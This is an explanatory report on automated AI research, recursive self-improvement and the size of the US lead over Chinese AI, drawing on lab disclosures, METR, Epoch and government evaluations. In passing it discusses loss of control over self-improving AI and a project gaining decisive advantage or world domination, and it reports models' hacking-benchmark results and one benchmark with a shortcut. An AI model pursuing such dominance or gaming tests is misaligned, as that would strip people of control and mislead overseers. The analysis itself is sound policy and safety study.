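# Lead Time and Self-Improving AI in Forecasts of US-China Competition

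## Why the first to automate AI research might win

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world, and Chinese companies match them some months later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the delay at about six or seven months. A policymaker in Washington who accepts a figure like that has to decide how to use the lead. The United States could race to get so far ahead that China never catches up, slow down to test and secure its systems while it is still ahead, or use its lead to bargain for an agreement with Beijing.

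A six-month lead matters little in most technologies, but it might matter in AI because AI systems have begun to do some of the work of building better AI systems, mostly by writing code and running experiments. This is called automated AI research, and its complete form would include choosing what to study. If this makes progress speed itself up, the first country to automate AI research could turn a six-month lead into one that its rival never closes. Much of the argument over US-China competition in AI depends on how likely that is.

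### The companies and what they compete with

The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and Xiaomi. People in the field call these commercial companies laboratories, or labs.

A model is the core program of an AI system. A company trains a model by having computers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it does well on text, code and practice problems. This takes compute, the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, that companies use to train, test and run their models. Compute also limits research, because researchers have to test most new ideas on chips before they know whether they work.

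Export controls are legal limits on what firms may sell abroad. In October 2022 the Biden administration used them to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Customs officers can look for chips in shipments, but much of what makes a model good can cross a border as information. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires a great many of the stronger model's answers but not its weights. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting," from cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying close behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, published or leaked methods, theft, and training data that gets cheaper after a few months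 on the market.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's winner

The idea of a machine that improves itself is much older than any of these companies. Good (1966), a British mathematician, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

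Good gave a reason to think that each machine could build a better one, but no reason to think that the steps would come quickly. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress could continue forever and still become very slow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion by its speed, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, thinks such an explosion is possible based on preliminary evidence, but lists frictions that could prevent it, including diminishing returns and a shortage of compute for experiments.

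Good's passage also mentions no rivals, only humankind and a machine. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, considered competitors in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. The project would need what he called a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of the chapter for a reading group, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Writers on policy tend to mean a superiority large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, which is nearly as demanding. Both standards are very high. The United States has had the world's strongest armed forces for decades and still has to bargain with other nuclear powers.

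Bostrom argues that whether any project clears that bar depends on the gap between the leader and the next project, which depends a good deal on the speed of the "takeoff", the climb from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. In some past technology races, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. A six-month lead in AI would therefore be ordinary, but the speed of the climb would be new. If the climb takes ten years, a follower six months behind stays close throughout. If it takes three months, the leader finishes before the follower starts. And if progress accelerates during the climb, even a follower that starts before the leader finishes may be far weaker at that point.

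Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, dissented in the same post. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A larger team would need a smaller jump, and Chan and colleagues note that the leading AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. By the same arithmetic, a company spending a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump, which is still large. Christiano's point about spread has held up better than his 10,000-fold figure. A group of Chinese companies is half a year behind, which is roughly what one would expect if the technology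 is spreading.

### How the idea reached Washington

Transformer, an AI policy publication that considers the race story overblown, traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The fear of losing permanently came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when three ideas became popular together in US policy circles: that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance.

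Two essays from 2024 took these ideas further. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of allied countries build AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips. In "The free world must prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would give a decisive economic and military advantage.

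The Trump administration kept the word "race", but several of its officials used it to mean a contest for market share. A person can want to win that contest while thinking that self-improving machines are a fantasy. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that winning means a world that runs on American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

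Chinese officials write about AI as a general-purpose technology, much like electricity. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer. But some Chinese engineers talk about AI improving itself. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's models, told policymakers and investors in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. It is fair to doubt that Beijing is racing towards AGI, but the importance of the lead depends only on whether Chinese companies reach the same abilities later than American ones, whatever Beijing intends and whatever route the companies take.

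### The argument in five premises

Put in steps, the argument that runs from Good to Washington is this:

1. There is a threshold at which automated AI research makes progress speed itself up without more human researchers, and it is near.
2. An American laboratory will reach the threshold first, by a known margin.
3. Crossing the threshold widens the margin.
4. The leading side can turn the margin into lasting power.
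5. So the size of the lead should govern policy.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly breaks down a related argument, that countries should drop AI regulation to win. It divides the argument into three claims and rejects them all: that a lead would last, that deregulating would speed up development, and that the net strategic effect would be positive. The five steps above are harder to dismiss as a set, because the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

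Experts disagree about whether a threshold is within reach. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported that the participants reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. They also doubted that new data would settle the question, because the two camps started from different assumptions about how AI research works. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, later wrote that recursive self-improvement, the loop in which each AI system helps build a better successor, was starting to happen across the industry. Helping to build a successor falls short of the threshold, however. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that productivity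 gains had not yet reached it, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

The usual estimate of the American lead, six or seven months, comes from comparing the dates on which companies released their models to the public, but a company that automates AI research will probably do so with a model it has not released. ChinaTalk suggests that the true lead is probably a couple of months longer, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their best models back for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The lead could also shrink overnight if somebody stole a leading American model.

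The argument depends on whether the first country to automate AI research would then widen its lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents think that it must. In their view, once AI does most of the research, the quality of a country's AI sets the pace of its research, so the side with the better AI improves faster and the gap can only grow. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues instead that AI knowledge leaks, competitors rapidly copy it, and the "race" has no finish line. Both mechanisms are plausible. Better AI would speed up the leader's research, but faster progress would also give competitors more to copy. Whether the lead grows depends on whether the leader makes advances faster than its competitors can copy them.

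A country would also have to turn the lead into national power, which isn't automatic because the lead belongs to companies. KatjaGrace observed that AI systems could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties controlled different copies. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, but they allow that slow experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation might hold back even superhuman systems. Winning also depends on Good's proviso about docility. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect equally fast progress but think people will lose control of the result, so the first country over the threshold would win nothing.

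The last step follows less strictly from the others than the word "so" implies. Basing policy on the size of the lead requires some idea of how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and getting no clear answer. She concluded from the policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

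### Three policies from the same premises

Some people want to race to automate AI research, some want to slow down before that point, and others want to negotiate over it. Although they disagree about almost everything a government should do next, most of them believe that AI research will be automated soon, that an American company will probably do it first, and that this could widen the company's lead.

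Those who favor racing want the lead to widen, and think any month that America gives up is a month for its rival. Leavy (2026) makes this argument against Amodei's plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei thinks the self-improvement loop has already begun, and fears that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces. He therefore wants "pacing", a deliberate slowing of the growth in capability so that safety work can keep up. But he would limit the slowdown to the size of the democracies' lead. If they slow down by more than that, he warns, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Chan and colleagues worry that a country that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to take or threaten preemptive action before that happens. This is part of their case for negotiating international agreements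 and funding research into how to verify them.

All three policies get much of their urgency from the belief that crossing the threshold widens the gap. If China crossed six months late and stayed only six months behind, America would have little to gain by racing and could slow down without much fear. Neither side would need a treaty to stop the other from pulling far ahead, though they might still want one to deal with accidents.

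The three policies are also easier to combine than their advocates' disputes suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for coordination with China on safety, continued export controls, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A bigger lead would allow a longer slowdown, so he wants the same chip controls as many people who want to race.

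Others accept that self-improving AI is dangerous but don't think the lead matters. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book in favor of stopping, argues that AI researchers are nowhere near able to choose what a superintelligence will want, so the outcome is the same whoever builds it. On this view, extending a lead from six months to six years would not change the outcome.

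## What counts as AI that builds better AI, and how close the laboratories are

Whether the threshold is near depends on what people mean by AI that builds better AI. They use the idea for at least four situations:

1. Assisted research: people run the research, and AI helps with parts of it.
2. Automated coding: AI does all the programming, while people decide what to build and which experiments to run.
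3. Automated research: AI also picks the questions, designs the experiments and interprets the results, so the research could go on without people.
4. Self-sustaining acceleration: each improvement speeds up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner, without more human researchers.

The argument for a lasting lead requires self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly have AI-assisted research, but most of the evidence people cite to argue that self-sustaining acceleration is near shows how much AI helps researchers.

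The four situations don't have to arrive in order. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) points out that fully automated research might only sustain the current rate of progress. Progress could also accelerate while people still make many of the decisions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for missing the possibility that research would speed up a lot before it was fully automated.

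### Why faster coding is not the same as faster research

Toner and colleagues divide AI research into engineering, such as writing code, fixing bugs and monitoring experiments, and science, such as forming hypotheses, choosing between ideas and allocating chips. AI helps most with the engineering. They also rank the work in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting a strategy. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) for the top two levels.

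In a hypothetical ten-week research project, the researchers spend four weeks writing code, four weeks waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips, and two weeks deciding what to try and working out what the results mean. An AI that makes coding ten times faster would cut the four weeks of coding to two working days. The project would then take 6.4 weeks, so the research would be only about 1.6 times faster.

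This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In the example, *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 10. Even if coding took no time, the project would take six weeks.

The next round of improvement helps even less. Suppose the project produces a model that makes coding a hundred times faster than it was at the start. The following project takes 6.04 weeks instead of 6.4, so the second tenfold improvement saves less than two working days. If faster coding were the only effect, the acceleration would stop almost immediately, however good the coding became.

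The example assumes a fixed wait for chips, which makes it too pessimistic in one way and too optimistic in another. An AI with good judgement might shorten the wait by choosing experiments that need less compute, or by writing code that runs faster on the same chips. But if every team finishes its code early, they all want the chips at once and the wait gets longer.

The experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about which of these effects would be stronger. Some expected AI to clear each bottleneck soon after reaching it, so that a productivity gain of 20% would grow to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. In other models, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the overall pace, or researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of human work. Research could also become highly automated and progress still stall, because the results were too small to sustain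 further improvement.

Anthropic has already hit this kind of bottleneck. Human code review became the constraint as Claude produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. In an internal study from October, summarised in iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), Anthropic estimated that reading everything from interactive sessions with Claude could take some teams more than half the working week.

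### What the laboratories report about themselves

Outsiders can test a released model, but Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Outsiders depend on what AI companies choose to publish about that speedup.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index. The scale it uses, from the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI collaborates under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

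That is a very fast rise, but "leads" suggests more control than Claude has. A person still chooses the task and checks the result, so Claude could lead every task at Anthropic without setting the direction of any of the research. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

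OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and assessed the results. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, rarely did high-level planning.

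The company published more detailed figures in November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. That is an important kind of programming, so a company with these agents has not yet automated coding, let alone research.

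OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. If researchers have learned what the agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not changed. If they now hand over harder tasks, the agents have improved by more than the table shows.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. They credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that one of them credited Codex with key insights, and another said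 his own idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. A handful of interviews is weak evidence, but there is very little evidence of any kind about the upper part of the ladder.

The most informative figure may be the share of their team's headcount that researchers would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, which OpenAI treats as a sign of how much they value their tools. The median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The real figure could be lower, because a team that loses 40% of its people probably loses less than 40% of its output. In answer to a separate question, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, which implies a multiplier of about 1.4 by the same rough arithmetic.

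People give much higher numbers when asked directly how much AI speeds them up. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic in October, users of its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. In METR's developer trials (2026), AI made open-source developers take 19% longer over their tasks in early 2025. Later tests suggested a speed-up, but METR could not measure it well because developers withheld the tasks that AI helped with most. METR also found developers' own estimates quite unreliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also doubted an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and put the true figure nearer 1.55, with low confidence.

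Even if a twelvefold gain on some tasks were real, research as a whole would speed up by less. By Amdahl's law, if people did 55% of the work twelve times faster and the rest at the old speed, research would go about twice as fast.

### An outside look at Anthropic

METR reached a similar estimate after its staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the conclusions Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

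The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. On that measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other laboratories. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The benchmarks also mostly test work with clear answers, where AI tends to improve fastest.

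Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He presumably believes that competitors could copy at least part of it. That matters for the lead because an advantage competitors can copy from a document is much easier to lose than one that depends on owning more chips.

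A doubled pace is a big change, but it is still compatible with assisted research. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. A company could double its pace once and then stay there. The acceleration sustains itself only if better models keep raising the pace, which requires each advance to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it had little confidence in its conclusion.

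### Reasons to think the loop is not yet running

Two months before METR's report, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its own pace. Cunningham and co-authors also concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough. These findings conflict with METR's less than they seem to, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, and estimates had been rising as new models arrived. Zvi cites at least 1.5 from the documentation for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from that for Haiku 5.5, before METR's 1.9. The rise could be real, but the interval around METR's estimate is wide enough to include both earlier ones.

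Data from outside Anthropic show much less acceleration. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, according to IFP. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, against Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but it covers a different period. OpenAI's researchers also use agents all day, so either Anthropic is getting far more from AI than OpenAI is, or one of the measurements is misleading.

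Capabilities can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

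Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read OpenAI's data in September as showing flat performance on the company's real research tasks. But OpenAI's November figures show that success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. Even those figures cover separate tasks, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that more research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster.

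IFP cites a more direct test of automated research, in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. They proposed and tested their own hypotheses for several days and achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget. But the models were probably working towards a numerical score, which would have let them measure their progress. Much of a senior researcher's job is deciding what is worth trying before there is any such score. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests this sort of judgement in safety research, and Zvi reports that, with a shortcut removed, scores on it decline over time and some fall below chance. That could mean newer models have worse judgement, or only that they disagree with whoever wrote the answers.

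There is fairly good evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic, but only thin evidence of self-sustaining acceleration anywhere. Toner and colleagues expect little data on the top rungs of the ladder until shortly before full automation, so the evidence for self-sustaining acceleration could change without much warning.

### What Chinese laboratories say and do

Chinese companies are trying to automate AI research too. In March, Luo Fuli of Xiaomi said that her field had begun to see "an implementable and actionable path" to "self-evolution". She was speaking at the Zhongguancun Forum, China's leading state-backed technology event, so Beijing is very likely aware of the idea. Chow, who reported her remarks, writes that leading Chinese companies and researchers are beginning to discuss self-improving systems. The same article also covers MiniMax, ByteDance, Alibaba's Qwen models and a project called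 ASI-Evolve.

Luo's statement gives a direction but no measurements, such as the share of research that AI leads, its success rate on tasks of known length or how much faster Xiaomi now works. Chinese companies build capable coding models, so they almost certainly use AI to assist their research, but how much it helps them is unknown. American companies looked much the same from outside until recently. Anthropic's fastest progress is in models it has not released, and a Chinese company could likewise be using better models than it sells.

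Running many agents is also expensive. At OpenAI's list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A laboratory short of chips would have to take the compute from its experiments or its customers, so it could copy the way OpenAI's researchers work and still benefit less.

### When the threshold might arrive

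The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures Anthropic considers possible: the trend stalls, AI makes companies vastly more efficient while people keep control of the direction, or AI becomes fully self-improving. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and sees itself on the second path. It is harder to say when any of this might happen, and the people who try are often forecasting different things.

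| Forecast or goal | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi (November 2026) | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd, same extrapolation | Plausibly near full automation of research | End of 2027 |
| Zvi (November 2026) | AI researchers far better than people might arrive, if trends continue | Within a year |
| OpenAI's goal, from Help Net Security | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
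| OpenAI and Anthropic leaders, cited by IFP | Full automation of AI research | By 2028 |
| METR's simple model, cited by IFP | AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks | By 2032 |

Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolated the curve of Anthropic's automation index. The curve is steep, but it covers only six months, and companies presumably hand the easiest work to AI first. If the remaining work is different in kind, the curve will flatten. Companies' own goals are even weaker evidence about timing, although OpenAI says it met its goal for an AI research intern on schedule.

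Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate the pace. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Zvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This suggests giving the earliest dates more weight than in the spring, though it doesn't show that they are right.

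The gap between the end of 2027 and 2032 is at least four years, or about eight times a six-month lead. The table leaves out people who expect progress to plateau first, and the chance that companies adopt speed limits like those Amodei proposes. None of the dates is a forecast of self-sustaining acceleration, which might begin before full automation, some time after it, or never.

A six-month lead can still matter even when the range of possible dates is wide. If the threshold is far away, it is probably far away for both countries, and an American company could still get there first. But the lead that matters is the one on the day somebody crosses the threshold. Today's lead is a reasonable guide to it if that day comes in late 2027. By 2032, the lead could have doubled or disappeared, and export controls or new chip factories would have had years to affect it.

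## How many months China is behind

The American lead in months is the time since an American model first reached the score that the best Chinese model has today. If the best Chinese model in June only matches the best American model of the previous December, China is six months behind.

One Chinese model from April 2026 was either two or eight months behind US models, depending on who chose the tests. Estimates also differ because people count from different dates or disagree about when one model has caught up with another.

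### From scores to months

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, which compared the two countries on its Capabilities Index, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and measured how long the US had had a better one, counting models within one point of each other as equal. China was seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four months to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model overtook GPT-4.

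The lag changes even when nobody has become better or worse at building AI. It grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops at once. OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, and by mid-December no Chinese model had overtaken it, so the lag had grown to eight months. A measurement taken the day after a big Chinese release will be much smaller than one taken the day before.

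The estimated lag also depends on the date one counts from. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, and in Epoch AI's later data it scored 149.94, practically the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released exactly eight months earlier. The first clearly better American model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. GLM-5.1 was therefore eight months behind if one counts from when American models reached its score, and less than five if one counts from when they passed it. Epoch counts from the later date, so its average is, if anything, slightly low.

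Epoch also measured a gap in points, this time between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. From January to May 2026 the open model was 8 points behind on average, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Points convert into months if one knows how fast the frontier (the best score so far) is rising:

months behind = 12 × (gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains in a year)

By Epoch's estimates the frontier gains 14 to 15 points a year, so 8 points come to about 6.5 to 7 months.

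When Epoch counted the time directly, however, it found that the open models were only four months behind. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from Epoch's generous rule for deciding when an open model had caught up. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months, close to the estimate based on points.

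This conversion from points to months holds only while the frontier advances at its present speed. If American progress doubled to 28 or 30 points a year, the same 8-point gap would equal a little over three months. China's lag in months could then halve without its models getting any closer in ability. Zvi made this point in *On Kimi K3* about a Chinese model released in July 2026, which he said was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now".

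Epoch AI's four-month estimate covers open models from any country, but Epoch found that the gap between open and closed models closely resembled the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. In April 2026, for example, Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max. Epoch's averages of seven months for China and four for open models cover different periods and define catching up differently, so they don't show that open models are closer to the frontier than Chinese ones. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open models were three months behind on average, slightly less than in early 2026.

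### Why the choice of tests matters so much

The US government's own estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Department of Commerce that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released about two months earlier.

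CAISI combined its tests with a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On this scale, raising a score from 90% to 97% takes about as much extra ability as raising it from 50% to 78%, so strong models remain distinguishable even when their scores are close to 100%. CAISI then rescaled the abilities, putting GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

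The results on individual tests show where the disagreement with DeepSeek comes from:

| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 71% | 32% |
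| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly not | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |

Companies can raise a model's scores on public tests, even without cheating, by training it on similar questions. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers try harder to raise their public scores. But the hacking challenges are public and show the widest gap in the table (although CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score from a subset of them), so a test's difficulty matters as well as whether it is private. When every good model gets nearly full marks in competition maths, the test can't reveal even a large lead.

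CAISI is not neutral, since NIST, the standards institute that houses it, describes it as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. There is also little sign that Chinese companies exaggerate their scores more than American ones. SPAR (2026), a small research project, compared 194 scores that laboratories reported with independent ones. The laboratories' own scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, and this gap did not differ significantly between the two countries. This suggests that the choice of tests explains more of the disagreement about DeepSeek than inflated scores do.

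Coding ability is especially important because so much of AI research consists of coding. Zhipu claimed that its GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, fell between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which uses Zhipu's newer name, found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the private coding test. It scored 42%, slightly below DeepSeek's model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before, suggesting a lag of six months. In hacking, the evaluation suggests a lag of only four months, because GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6.

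The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar spread. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a headline lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model both did worse at long simulated attacks on company networks. In an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been the best American model at hacking when it was new. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of this kind.

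UK AISI also warns against assuming that the gap will stay narrower. In April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability the institute had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps. If Chinese companies take longer to reproduce those gains, the lag will grow again.

### What happened with Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that America's commanding lead was gone. Its main evidence came from Arena, where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding and ranked above Opus 4.8 for general text.

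In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 noted that on the usual benchmarks, too, Kimi K3 looked comparable to American models that were 7 to 49 days old. That would imply a US lead of a few weeks, but scaling01 did not take the result at face value.

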